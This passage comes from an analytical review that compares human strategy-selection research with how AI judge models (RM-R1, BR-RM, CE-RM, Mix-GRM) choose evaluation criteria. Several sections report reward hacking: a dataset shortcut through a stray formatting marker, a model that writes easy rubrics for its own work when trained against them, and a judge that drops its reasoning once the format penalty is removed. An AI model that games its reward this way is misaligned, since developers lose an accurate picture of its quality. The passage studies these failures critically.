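where *r*_correct is the payoff for a correct choice, *β*ᵢ is the person's initial preference for strategy *i*, and the preferences add up to 1. The parameter *w* sets how much experience it takes to override them. The theory also allows for slips, in which a person selects a strategy but doesn't follow it.

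A short run shows why this kind of learning produces inertia. When Rieskamp fitted the theory to the participants in the 2006 experiment, the average *w* was 36 and the average initial preference for take-the-best was 0.61. If a correct choice is worth one point, the starting expectancies are about 22 for take-the-best and 14 for weighted adding. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the right strategy earns one point every time and the wrong one earns nothing, and that the right strategy changes after round 80. On average, the run goes like this:

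| Rounds completed | Take-the-best expectancy | Weighted adding expectancy | Chance of selecting take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 14 | 61% |
| 80 (payoffs change) | 83 | 14 | 86% |
| 160 | 83 | 30 | 73% |
| About 300 | 83 | 83 | 50% |

After the change, take-the-best gains no more points but keeps the 83 it has. Weighted adding gains a point whenever the person tries it, but at first that happens only about one round in seven. Weighted adding takes about 220 rounds to catch up, nearly three times as long as the first phase. In Rieskamp's own simulation, which used the fitted parameters and allowed losses as well as gains, weighted adding became the more likely choice about 100 rounds after the experiment would have ended.

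Real participants changed faster than that. Rieskamp tried to fix this by letting old rewards fade, replacing *q*ₜ₋₁(*i*) in the update with (1 − *φ*) · *q*ₜ₋₁(*i*). The average fitted *φ* was 0.07, which roughly halves the weight of a reward after ten rounds. Fading matched the groups' rate of change better, but it didn't improve the average prediction of individual choices. Both versions gave an average probability of 0.58 to the company the participant chose, compared with 0.33 for guessing, so they leave a lot unexplained. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the version with fading was better for only 30 of the 120 participants.

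The theory does better at explaining how people start. In an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, a correct choice between two companies earned 7 pence and each of six cues cost a penny. Buying all six left at most a penny of profit, while guessing without buying any earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who weighed costs against benefits in advance should have bought very few cues. But Rieskamp's fit indicated that 14 of the 24 participants initially preferred weighted adding. Take-the-best described the group's choices better only after participants had gained experience. By the end, Newell and colleagues counted 11 people who used it, nine who weighed more of the evidence and four who seemed to guess.

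Rieskamp also disputes the idea that people deliberate at the start and then run a routine. In the group that stayed in a compensatory environment, weighted adding gradually became more common over the first 80 rounds, which looks like continuous learning rather than an early decision. A single learning process could account for both the initial adaptation and the later inertia, but it doesn't explain why distraction should interfere with the learning.

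Training an AI judge on a verdict-only reward involves a similar loop. If the judge rarely samples a mode, training has few chances to reinforce it once it becomes better, which may be one reason some trained models collapse onto a single mode. A judge in use can be even more rigid than the participants, because if developers have stopped training it, it gets no feedback and won't move towards a better strategy however many items it evaluates.

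### Predicting which strategy will work

Rieskamp and Otto's theory learns which strategy works best on average, so it can't explain why people would use different strategies on two problems in a row. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), propose that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on the particular problem in front of them. They took the idea of rational metareasoning, choosing computations by their expected value, from AI research. A strategy's value on a problem is the reward it should bring minus the cost of the time it should take:

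value(*s*, problem) = E[reward] − *γ* · E[time]

Here *γ* is what the person could earn per unit of time by doing something else. Working out the true value would often take longer than using the most accurate strategy, so Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people estimate it from features *f*ₖ that they can see quickly, such as the number of options or the highest probability:

estimated value = Σₖ *a*ₖ,ₛ · *f*ₖ − *γ* · Σₖ *b*ₖ,ₛ · *f*ₖ

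Each strategy *s* has its own weights *a*, which predict reward, and *b*, which predict time. After using a strategy, the person updates that strategy's weights. To choose a strategy, the model draws a plausible set of weights for each one, given past experience, and selects the strategy with the highest value under that draw. It therefore sometimes selects a strategy whose value is uncertain over the one that looks best so far.

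In Payne and colleagues' gambling experiment, students shifted their search from one set of gambles to the next without seeing any outcomes until the end. A theory in which only rewards change how likely a strategy is to be chosen can't explain this shift. Lieder and Griffiths' model, trained beforehand on simulated problems, used more lexicographic choice and elimination by aspects when the probabilities were unequal. It also predicted that time pressure would markedly increase the use of both strategies, but the students' search order hardly changed under time pressure.

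In a new experiment, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is fast on lists that are short or nearly in order but extremely slow on long lists in reverse order, where merge sort is much better. After practising both, participants saw new lists and said which method they would use. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists but only 30% of the long, nearly sorted ones and 27% of the short ones. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so a learner that tracked only average success would have favoured it for every list. Lieder and Griffiths's own model also failed when they removed the list features from it.

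This is good evidence that people use the features of a problem to choose a method, but weaker evidence about how they learn to do it. A participant who understood cocktail sort could have worked out, without using results from practice, that a long reversed list would need a huge number of swaps. In fact, 83% of people chose well, compared with 70.5% of the model's simulated participants.

Another of their experiments used a task like the stock market game. Participants made 100 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan, based on three to six ratings whose reliability was stated. Take-the-best and weighted adding gave different answers on every decision, and each was right half the time, so always using one of them, or learning which was better on average, would give the right answer on only 50% of trials. Participants' choices matched the appropriate strategy 76.2% of the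 time overall, rising from 70.4% in the first ten trials to 80.4% in the last ten.

Lieder and Griffiths admit that people might have done this with a single strategy that works on both kinds of trial. Kämmer and colleagues mention one candidate, a version of weighted adding that weights each cue by its log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of being right to its chance of being wrong. This gives a 90% reliable rating a weight of 2.2 and a 60% one a weight of 0.4, so one 90% rating outweighs three 60% ratings, as it does in take-the-best. But two 90% ratings outweigh one 95% rating, by 4.4 to 2.9, as they do in ordinary weighted adding. With the reliabilities in the experiment, this rule is right on every trial where take-the-best is right and on many of the others. Participants scored 73% on the first trial, before they had any feedback, so some of them may already have been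 using a rule like this.

The simpler reinforcement theory, strategy selection learning, also fits some data better. Rieskamp and Otto had people make 168 investment choices in an environment where one strategy was consistently better. Lieder and Griffiths' model reproduced the gradual shift towards that strategy, but its squared error was more than twice that of strategy selection learning. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the comparison depends on assuming people had only two strategies to choose from. That may be true, but the same assumption applied to both theories. Using a problem's features to choose a strategy helps when the problems are mixed, but adds little when they all call for the same strategy.

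Lieder and Griffiths also used a virtual casino to test how people respond to a change. At first, high-stakes games were available, and thinking hard about low-stakes games was a waste of time. Then the low-stakes games became the only way to win. Over the last three blocks, the share of those games in which participants looked at any payoffs rose from 49% to 59%. They were adjusting, but after several minutes they still chose without looking at the payoffs in about four games out of ten.

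The casino change was visible, because each type of game had its own logo and the high-stakes logo disappeared. Bröder and Schiffer's companies looked the same before and after round 80. Learning from their features wouldn't have helped much, because only the relation between the features and the best strategy had changed. For an AI judge, this suggests that a distribution shift is worse when the items look the same as before. A judge that has learned to recognise mathematics may cope with a new sort of mathematics problem. It is more likely to fail if ordinary-looking chat answers begin to contain subtle factual errors, because nothing about the answers would prompt it to stop judging them quickly.

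### One process with an adjustable threshold

All of this assumes that people have several strategies and choose among them. They may instead use a single process and stop it earlier on some decisions than on others. In an evidence accumulation model, a person takes in cues one at a time, keeps a running total of how strongly the cues favour one option, and decides when the total passes a threshold.

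For the two companies in the earlier example, with the cues in order of validity, the running total in favour of A is 0.80 after the first cue, 0.10 after the second, −0.55 after the third and −1.15 after the fourth. A person with a threshold of 0.5 stops after one cue and picks A, as take-the-best would. With a threshold of 1, the same person goes on to the fourth cue and picks B, as weighted adding would. The apparent change of strategy is only a change in the threshold. Newell has compared the mind on this view to an adjustable spanner rather than a box of tools.

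Bröder and Newell accept that the choices in their experiments can't show whether people switched strategies or shifted a threshold, because either could look like the other. Newell, Collins and Lee found that a threshold model described individual differences well enough to justify its greater complexity. Other single-process theories include networks that take in all the cues at once. Rieskamp grants that when a strategy predicts someone's behaviour, saying that the person selected it is always an interpretation. Ten years after these reviews, Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner (2018) were still asking, in *Some Metatheoretical Reflections on Adaptive Decision Making and the Strategy Selection Problem*, which cognitive processes best model this kind of adaptation.

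Bröder and Newell's main reply is that a threshold doesn't remove the problem of selection. Someone who sets it too high buys useless cues, and someone who doesn't move it after the payoffs change shows the same inertia. A theory still has to explain how people set the threshold and why distraction makes them set it badly.

The sorting experiment suggests another reply to the objection. Cocktail sort and merge sort produce the same sorted list by different procedures, and participants named the one they wanted. No single threshold turns one procedure into the other. A threshold determines how much information people take in, but it doesn't by itself explain why Payne and colleagues' students changed the order in which they looked at it. The objection is therefore strongest for the stock market game, where the two strategies differ mainly in how soon a person stops.

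The same distinction applies to AI judges. An adjustable stopping point might describe most of the variation in how long Guo and colleagues' judges reason, but it can't describe RM-R1's choice between writing a rubric and solving the problem.

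## Judges that label the task and pick their own criteria: RM-R1 and BR-RM

RM-R1 chooses its evaluation strategy by labelling each question "Reasoning" or "Chat" before it compares the two answers. Under its prompt, "Reasoning" covers mathematics, coding and tasks that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers open-ended or factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions and general requests for help.

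If the judge labels the task "Reasoning", it first solves the problem itself, then uses its solution as a reference to evaluate both answers for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. If it labels the task "Chat", it writes a rubric for that question, weights each criterion, justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion. In both cases it quotes or summarises the answers before giving its verdict.

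Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 in two stages, starting from general-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the first stage, they trained the models to imitate about 8,700 evaluations by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter were wrong, mostly on harder chat items. OpenAI's o3 was given each failed draft with the correct verdict and wrote a corrected version. So for many of the hardest examples, o3 had the correct verdict before it wrote the rubric. Imitating these examples may still teach useful criteria, but it could also teach a judge to choose criteria that fit a verdict it has already formed.

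The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons, with the verdict-only reward described earlier.

### How the label gets its credit

For each comparison, the judge writes seven evaluations, and each earns +1 or −1 for its verdict. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average of the seven. It then makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely, including their task labels, and those with below-average rewards less likely.

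Suppose four evaluations begin with "Reasoning", three of which reach the right verdict, and three begin with "Chat", two of which do. The average reward is 0.43, so a right verdict is 0.57 above average and a wrong one is 1.43 below. The "Reasoning" evaluations add up to +0.29 and the "Chat" ones to −0.29. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs.) Training therefore pushes the judge towards "Reasoning" because of one extra right verdict, although nothing has checked whether the item was a reasoning task. If all seven verdicts are right, every difference is zero and training doesn't change how the judge labels the item, even if some of the labels are wrong.

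The formula that Chen and colleagues use also averages over the length of each evaluation. Training therefore adjusts a label at the start of a 200-word evaluation about five times as strongly as one at the start of a 1,000-word evaluation with the same result. If solving problems takes more text than writing rubrics, training will reinforce or discourage "Chat" labels more strongly than "Reasoning" labels. Chen and colleagues don't report evaluation lengths by label, so it is unclear whether this matters in practice.

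While cleaning their data, Chen and colleagues found a shortcut that a verdict-only reward can miss. In one source, which made up about 30% of a large public dataset, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that no accepted answer had. A judge could have earned +1 every time by looking for the marker, whatever label or rubric it wrote. They removed the source, but a less regular shortcut would be harder to find.

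### Questions that fit both labels

Suppose a user has taken two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times today and asks if it is safe to add a cold remedy containing another 1,000 mg. The question fits two categories in RM-R1's prompt. It is about safety, which falls under "Chat", but it also needs domain knowledge and some arithmetic, which fall under "Reasoning". Answer A is friendly and recommends reading the packet and seeing a doctor about any symptoms, but says one dose will be fine. Answer B bluntly says no, because the user has already reached 4,000 mg, the usual daily maximum for an adult.

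Under "Chat", the judge might weight caution at 40%, helpfulness at 30% and tone at 30%. If it rates A at 8, 8 and 9 out of 10 on these criteria and B at 8, 6 and 5, A wins 8.3 to 6.5. Under "Reasoning", the judge calculates that the user has had 4 × 2 × 500 = 4,000 mg and shouldn't take any more, so it marks A's advice as wrong and picks B.

A better rubric would include accuracy, and the judge could do the sum while applying a rubric. But only the "Reasoning" instructions require the judge to work out an answer.

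Labelling every safety question "Reasoning" would cause a different problem. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, a judge that solves the problem first would have to write the instructions, then compare a refusal with them and find that the two don't match. This is presumably why the prompt puts safety under "Chat". Some items need both a check of the facts and a judgment about harm, and neither label covers both.

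Chen and colleagues report a borderline case in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Two versions of the judge labelled the request "Chat" but reached opposite verdicts. The version that had skipped the imitation stage gave relevance 40% of the weight, had no criterion for accuracy and picked the wrong answer. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and picked the right one. Since both versions used the same label, the verdicts differed because of the criteria.

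The full model's reasons are less convincing than its verdict. It criticised the losing answer for listing vision loss, although sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. It also called the symptoms in the winning answer more representative, although that list left out jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two well-known signs of the disease. The judge might have caught these mistakes if it had first written its own list of symptoms, unless it lacks the medical knowledge to do so.

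### What the labelling step adds

The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 81.2 across three benchmarks: RewardBench; RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and ignore style; and RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios. The best model in the comparison that outputs only a number, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8. It beat RM-R1 on RewardBench (95.1 to 91.4) but lost on RM-Bench (70.9 to 79.1).

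Chen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to the 32-billion-parameter model and tested each version on RewardBench to see which parts mattered.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Also writes a rubric for every item | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
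| Also labels items, and solves those labelled "Reasoning" | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Also imitates stronger models first (full RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Labelling raised the average by 0.7 points. Nearly all of this came from reasoning items, where accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Accuracy on chat fell by 0.7 points, but this is too small to mean much because it amounts to two or three of the 358 items in that category.

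Adding the labelling step also meant that the judge solved some items itself, instead of writing a rubric for every one. The gain on reasoning could come entirely from solving problems first, in which case a judge that did so on every item might have scored just as well on reasoning. Chen and colleagues don't test that judge, or one given the correct labels, so we can't tell from their results how much the judge's own choice contributes.

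RewardBench is also a poor benchmark for measuring the effect of labelling. Chen and colleagues trained another version of the model to give its verdict without reasoning, and it scored 90.9 on RewardBench, only half a point below the full RM-R1. On RMB the gap was 7.1 points (65.9 against 73.0), so a test of labelling there would have been more informative.

Chen and colleagues also built a version of RM-R1 without labels, using models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. Its prompt mentions neither labels nor rubrics. At 32 billion parameters it averaged 81.5, slightly more than the labelled version. On RM-Bench's mathematics items, where the labelled version's instruction to solve the problem first should help most, the unlabelled version scored 91.8 and the labelled one 80.2. This isn't a fair test of the label, because DeepSeek's models had already learned from 800,000 reasoning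 examples. But it does suggest that a judge with enough training in reasoning can do well on mathematics without being told to solve the problem. At 7 billion parameters, the unlabelled version scored 69.2, lower than the labelled version's 73.9.

Chen and colleagues call the labelling step "indispensable", which seems too strong when the evidence is a 0.7-point difference in a test that can't isolate the step's effect. They also don't report how often the judge chose the right label or how often it used each one. They could easily have done a rough check of the labels, because they list every training source as chat, safety or reasoning, and the benchmarks are sorted into similar categories. Agreement with those categories still wouldn't prove that the judge chose the more accurate procedure. That would take a forced-mode test, in which the judge evaluates the same items under each set of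 instructions.

### Choosing what to look for

A judge can also choose which qualities to examine. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, introduced a judge called BR-RM, for "branch-and-rethink reward model", that works in two turns. In the first, it picks one to three dimensions from a fixed list and notes any serious problems that each answer has on them. Jiao and colleagues describe nine dimensions, but their printed prompt lists eight:

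- information accuracy
- computational precision
- logical reasoning
- implementation capability (whether code works)
- safety awareness
- response completeness
- instruction adherence
- communication clarity

In the second turn, the judge sees the answers again along with its notes. It classifies the task and applies an order of priorities for that type. For factual and technical tasks, correctness comes first, then process, then presentation. For creative tasks, the user's intent comes first. For tasks with strict instructions, following them comes first. The judge then gives its verdict.

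Jiao and colleagues designed BR-RM to fix what they call judgment diffusion, where a judge comments briefly on many qualities and examines none of them properly. They had GPT-4o sort the sentences written by Guo and colleagues' reasoning judge according to the quality each one assessed. On code tasks, about 25% of that judge's text addressed whether the code worked, while over 75% of BR-RM's text addressed either that or computational precision. But BR-RM's instructions tell it to concentrate on a few qualities, so this difference mostly shows that it follows them. The accuracy results are better evidence that the design improves judgments.

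BR-RM averaged 84.2 on the same three benchmarks with 14 billion parameters, and 82.6 with 8 billion. Both scores are higher than the 81.2 that RM-R1 averaged with 32 billion. Some of that lead probably comes from BR-RM's newer Qwen base models and extra training data. Comparisons between versions of BR-RM avoid this problem.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
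| Full BR-RM | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both steps in a single turn | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Two turns, but no choice of dimensions | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| No penalty for breaking the format | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Separate reward for the choice of dimensions | 77.2 | 79.9 |

Removing the choice of dimensions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in the smaller model and 1.7 in the larger. A single turn with the choice did better than two turns without it, so choosing seems to matter a bit more than a second turn. Accuracy fell with three or four turns, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that the judge starts finding errors that aren't there when it checks too often.

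This is better evidence for letting a judge choose its criteria than RM-R1's test, but it still doesn't show that the judge chooses well. Any narrow focus might help, including one a developer sets for each type of task. Jiao and colleagues report that BR-RM picked safety awareness on 91% of RM-Bench's safety items and implementation capability on 94% of its code items. A simple rule based on the type of task would make nearly the same choices, so BR-RM still needs to be compared with such a rule.

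Without the format penalty, the judge learned to skip much of its reasoning and write little more than the verdict, but its average score fell by less than a point. Jiao and colleagues don't say how often the judge did this, but if it was common, writing out the choice of dimensions can't add much to accuracy.

Like RM-R1's reward, BR-RM's depends only on the verdict, apart from the format penalty. Jiao and colleagues also tried rewarding the choice of dimensions separately, by comparing the judge's results with and without the first turn. This nearly doubled the computation, and the judge became much worse because the signal was rare and erratic.

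Measuring the value of a choice one item at a time is very noisy when the average benefit is only two points. Suppose the judge is right 86% of the time with the first turn and 84% without it. If the two runs err independently, exactly one of them is right on about 26% of items, and the run with the first turn is the right one in just 54% of those cases. Nearly half of the signals would therefore wrongly favor skipping the first turn.

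### Flaws on dimensions the judge didn't pick

The first turn's instructions tell BR-RM to focus its search for problems on the dimensions it chose. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that uses no external libraries, and the judge picks three dimensions, the maximum allowed: implementation capability, computational precision and logical reasoning. Both answers run correctly, but one imports an external library. The judge could easily write "None identified" for both, because breaking the user's rule comes under instruction adherence, which it didn't pick.

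The judge can still read the answers in the second turn. But its instructions are to apply the priorities to the findings from the first turn, and in this example there are none. It might detect the library anyway, or it might pick the answer with clearer comments.

BR-RM's second turn can go beyond the dimensions it chose, as in one case Jiao and colleagues describe. The user wanted a C++ function that sorts a list and removes numbers containing an even digit. BR-RM checked implementation, precision and adherence, and found no serious problems in either answer. It then chose the answer with a working example program over the one whose example was commented out. That difference is closer to completeness, which BR-RM hadn't picked. But it was easy to see, and a subtle factual error might not be. Jiao and colleagues don't measure how often BR-RM misses a flaw because the flaw falls under a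 dimension it didn't choose.

BR-RM can reach a verdict from the most important attribute alone, like the lexicographic rule in Payne and colleagues' simulation. BR-RM should therefore also do best when one kind of error clearly decides which answer is better, as with a bug in code. Looking at only three dimensions makes it harder to fairly judge an essay that has minor weaknesses on six.

### Criteria written before seeing the answers

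*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing matters when a judge writes its own criteria. Qwen3-Max, a large general model, scored one answer at a time in three ways: after free analysis, with new criteria written for each answer, or with one set of criteria written from the question alone and used for every answer.

| Method | RewardBench (2 answers per question) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
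|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| New criteria for each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| One set of criteria per question | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

Fixed criteria did best on all three benchmarks. Their advantage over using new criteria for each answer rose from 0.3 points with two answers to 1.5 with six. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of answers. That makes sense, but the benchmarks differ in other ways, and three are too few to establish a trend.

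Scores based on different criteria aren't really comparable. Suppose answer A scores 6 for accuracy and 9 for style, and answer B scores 9 for accuracy and 6 for style. If the judge gives accuracy 30% of the weight for A but 60% for B, with the rest going to style, A wins 8.1 to 7.8. If accuracy gets 60% for both, B wins 7.8 to 7.2. A judge that adapts its criteria to each answer can end up grading every answer on its strengths.

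Writing criteria from the question alone also keeps the answers from influencing the criteria. RM-R1 and BR-RM both read the answers before they choose a label, a rubric or dimensions. A model trained on their scores could in principle learn to write answers that steer this choice, for instance by sounding conversational so that the judge doesn't check the facts. But nobody can foresee every flaw when fixing criteria in advance, so Hu and colleagues' prompt lets the judge adjust a score for something the criteria don't cover.

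CE-RM-4B is a judge with 4 billion parameters, trained with a separate reward for its criteria. For each training question, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to score both the better and the worse answer twice. This gives four pairings per set, and a set earns 0.75 if the better answer scores higher in three of them. Training compares the four sets only with each other.

This reward still comes from verdicts, but it applies specifically to the criteria, and averaging over several evaluations makes it less noisy. The training seems to help, since the finished judge's average accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.0% when Hu and colleagues had it use criteria from an earlier version without this training. The effect is small, but the test directly measures how much the improved criteria add to accuracy, which neither RM-R1's nor BR-RM's tests do.

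The effect of fixed criteria was larger when Hu and colleagues used judges to train another model. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.5 on Arena-Hard before this training. Training with CE-RM-4B raised the score to 75.7, while training with a similar judge that wrote new criteria for each answer raised it only to 71.0. Arena-Hard also uses an AI judge, so both results may partly reflect that judge's biases. But the gap is well outside the reported margins of about two points, and it recurred when the model wrote eight answers per question instead of four.

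### Do the criteria decide the verdict?

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, argue that rubrics generated by simple prompting contain many redundant criteria. Most examples in the dataset they examined had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few at random and retrained the judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. Another possible explanation is that the judge doesn't rely much on the rubric. Deleting the whole rubric, or replacing it with one from an unrelated question, would help distinguish between these explanations.

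Their solution is nearly the opposite of Hu and colleagues'. A large model analyses both answers in detail, quoting the passages that support each point, then writes a short rubric about the differences that matter. Liu and colleagues keep only the rubrics that lead to the correct verdict, and train a smaller model to write similar ones. With these rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge that they hadn't trained scored 81.1 on the hardest part of RM-Bench, compared with 76.1 for the BR-RM of the same size.

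The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues' judge scores answers separately, so it needs a common standard. Liu and colleagues' judge compares two answers using one rubric, so the standard is already the same for both. But a rubric written after studying the answers can still unfairly favour one of them, and keeping only the rubrics that led to the right verdict won't remove those that did so for bad reasons.

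### When a model writes the standard for its own work

Self-written criteria are riskier when the model that writes them benefits from meeting them. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a rubric and then an answer. A separate model checked the answer against that rubric and a reference rubric, and both results counted towards the reward. They warn that a model trained this way could earn a high reward by writing a few trivial criteria, so they added a reward that is highest at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen.

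When they removed that reward, the average number of criteria on EvalAgent, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the model's score fell from 50.1 to 45.6. The rubrics now had a few broad criteria that each merged several requirements. This also makes the standard less demanding, though it isn't quite the trivial rubric they had warned about. Rewarding the number of criteria is a crude remedy, since ten easy criteria would earn the full bonus.

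Yu and colleagues also tested the rubrics as guides for a separate AI judge on RewardBench 2. The judge scored 71.7 with rubrics from the model before reinforcement learning. Training the model only against reference rubrics raised this to 74.6, while training it only against its own rubrics lowered it to 68.1, below the 71.3 the judge scored with rubrics from the original, untrained model. Yet training against its own rubrics improved the model's own answers, raising its average score on three instruction-following tests from 53.2 to 57.2. The model had become better at meeting its own rubrics even though they were now worse standards for judging other answers.

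RM-R1's training doesn't encourage easy criteria, because the reward comes from a label in the dataset and a criterion that both answers meet doesn't help the judge pick the right one. Training could encourage them if developers based the reward on the judge's own rubric, for example because they had run out of labelled comparisons. Yu and colleagues' self-scored model would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only its answers.

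The reference rubrics in this study came from a synthetic dataset, so the gap between 68.1 and 74.6 doesn't show how self-written rubrics compare with human ones. For a closer comparison, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash match the model's criteria with EvalAgent's, which come from expert advice on the web. About 71% of the criteria from the model trained with both rewards had a match, but they covered only about 44% of the experts' criteria. So the model's criteria were mostly reasonable, and the larger problem was omissions. This model had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might omit less.

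Omissions like these are hard to notice from a verdict, so it helps to check the rubrics themselves. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Think Before You Score* for a judge of AI-generated images. They used human experts and a teacher model for annotation, and the process included reviewing the rubrics for coverage, redundancy and whether each criterion could be verified. They then trained the judge on about 48,000 examples, each with a set of criteria, a yes-or-no judgment on each criterion and a final score. This takes much more work than collecting verdicts, but it gives the judge examples of good criteria as well as correct scores.

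## Mix-GRM: a judge that learns to match its reasoning to the task

RM-R1 labels each item before it compares the answers, whereas Mix-GRM chooses its style of evaluation without labeling it. Zhang and colleagues trained Mix-GRM on examples of two styles, breadth and depth, then trained it further with a reward based only on its verdicts. They also trained otherwise similar judges on only one of the styles. Chen and colleagues ran no such comparison for RM-R1, so the Mix-GRM results are a better guide to how much the choice helps.

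In the breadth style, the judge compares two answers on many criteria and bases its verdict on all of them. In the depth style, it solves the problem itself, then uses its solution to compare the answers on one to three criteria. Zhang and colleagues expected breadth to suit "preference" tasks such as open-ended chat, where a good answer has to be helpful, clear and appropriate in tone. They expected depth to suit "correctness" tasks such as mathematics and code, where one mistake can make an answer worthless.

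Breadth evaluations average 824 tokens and depth evaluations 702, so the choice between them has little to do with effort. Neither style is a shortcut like the lexicographic rule in Payne and colleagues' simulation.

### Building examples of each style

Zhang and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, write ordinary evaluations of pairs of answers. A language model then broke each evaluation into units, typically three to five. Each unit has a criterion, a judgment of both answers on that criterion, and a note of which answer is better on it.

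To make a breadth example, the researchers took at least two evaluations of the same pair and merged their units. They combined criteria that meant the same thing into one, and marked it as favouring whichever answer most of the original units had favoured. In a separate test, accuracy rose as they merged more evaluations, up to four. But keeping only the ten most common criteria worked better than keeping all of them, probably because many of the rare ones were noise. However, this filter would also remove a serious flaw that only one of the four evaluations had noticed.

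To make a depth example, the model solved the problem and picked the one to three most important criteria from the list. It then discarded the old judgments and wrote new ones, with instructions to treat the solution as true. This is a good way to catch errors if the solution is right, but a wrong solution may lead the judge to mark down the better answer for disagreeing with it.

About 90% of the breadth examples and 88% of the depth examples were accurate. Zhang and colleagues kept the inaccurate ones, because removing them improved the trained judge by only 0.3 points.

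Training had two stages, starting from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate about 9,000 examples, all of which used breadth for preference tasks and depth for correctness tasks. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 21,000 comparisons. It evaluated each comparison eight times, and the reward depended only on the verdict.

### A case for each style

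Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which each style misses what the other catches. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is really a puppet of Pakistan. Answer A is a detailed discussion in English. Answer B, which is labelled as the better answer, is in Japanese and says that the word "puppet" is too simple.

The breadth evaluation first checks whether each answer is in the user's language, and it picks B. The depth evaluation first works out its own answer to the question, then compares the two answers on historical context and balance, and picks A because A has more detail. Working out an answer about Afghanistan didn't help, because A's decisive flaw was its language.

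The second case is a chemistry question about which of several reactions is most likely to occur. Answer A correctly picks zinc displacing silver from silver nitrate. Answer B picks magnesium displacing potassium from potassium nitrate, but discusses more of the options.

Silver's standard reduction potential is +0.80 volts and zinc's is −0.76, so the first reaction has a potential of 0.80 − (−0.76) = +1.56 volts and can happen on its own. Potassium's is −2.93 and magnesium's is −2.37, so the second reaction has a potential of −2.93 − (−2.37) = −0.56 volts and won't happen on its own.

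In the breadth evaluation, the judge credits B for analysing all the options and giving more detail, and picks B. Using more criteria didn't help, because both quoted criteria reward thoroughness, which the judge can assess without knowing the correct answer. In the depth evaluation, the judge works out that zinc and silver is the right choice before looking at either answer, then picks A.

These cases explain the idea well, but they don't fully support the division into two types of task. The language mismatch in the first case is as objective as the chemistry error in the second. A depth evaluation would have caught it if "same language as the user" had been one of its criteria, so the judge needed that particular criterion, not necessarily a lot of them.

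### What the wrong style costs

The table shows each judge's average accuracy across five benchmarks. The ordinary judge learned from the original evaluations, which had not been reworked into either style.

| Judge | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
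| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After the imitation stage, each style raised accuracy on its intended type of task and lowered it on the other. Breadth lowered accuracy on correctness tasks from the ordinary judge's 72.2 to 70.2, and depth lowered it on preference tasks from 68.2 to 65.9.

After reinforcement learning, the depth-only judge caught up with the breadth-only judge on preference, at 71.0 each, and was 6.2 points ahead on correctness. Using the depth-only judge for everything would therefore score as well as choosing the better of the two for each type of task. By this measure, the selection regret of always using depth is zero.

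One possible reason is that the depth-only judge learned to consider more criteria. It could use up to three, and the reward didn't penalize it for adding them. If so, the tie shows that a judge that starts from depth examples can still learn to do preference tasks well, not that a narrow evaluation is good enough for them.

The mixed judge still beat both single-style judges on both types of task. But choosing the better style for each type can't explain this, because perfect selection between the two single-style judges would score only 71.0 and 77.7.

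| Test items | Type, according to Zhang and colleagues | Breadth only | Depth only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | Preference | 86.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| RM-Bench, chat | Preference | 70.1 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| RMB, helpfulness | Preference | 79.2 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Preference | 28.8 | 26.3 | 37.5 |
| RewardBench, code | Correctness | 96.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
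| RewardBench, mathematics | Correctness | 69.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
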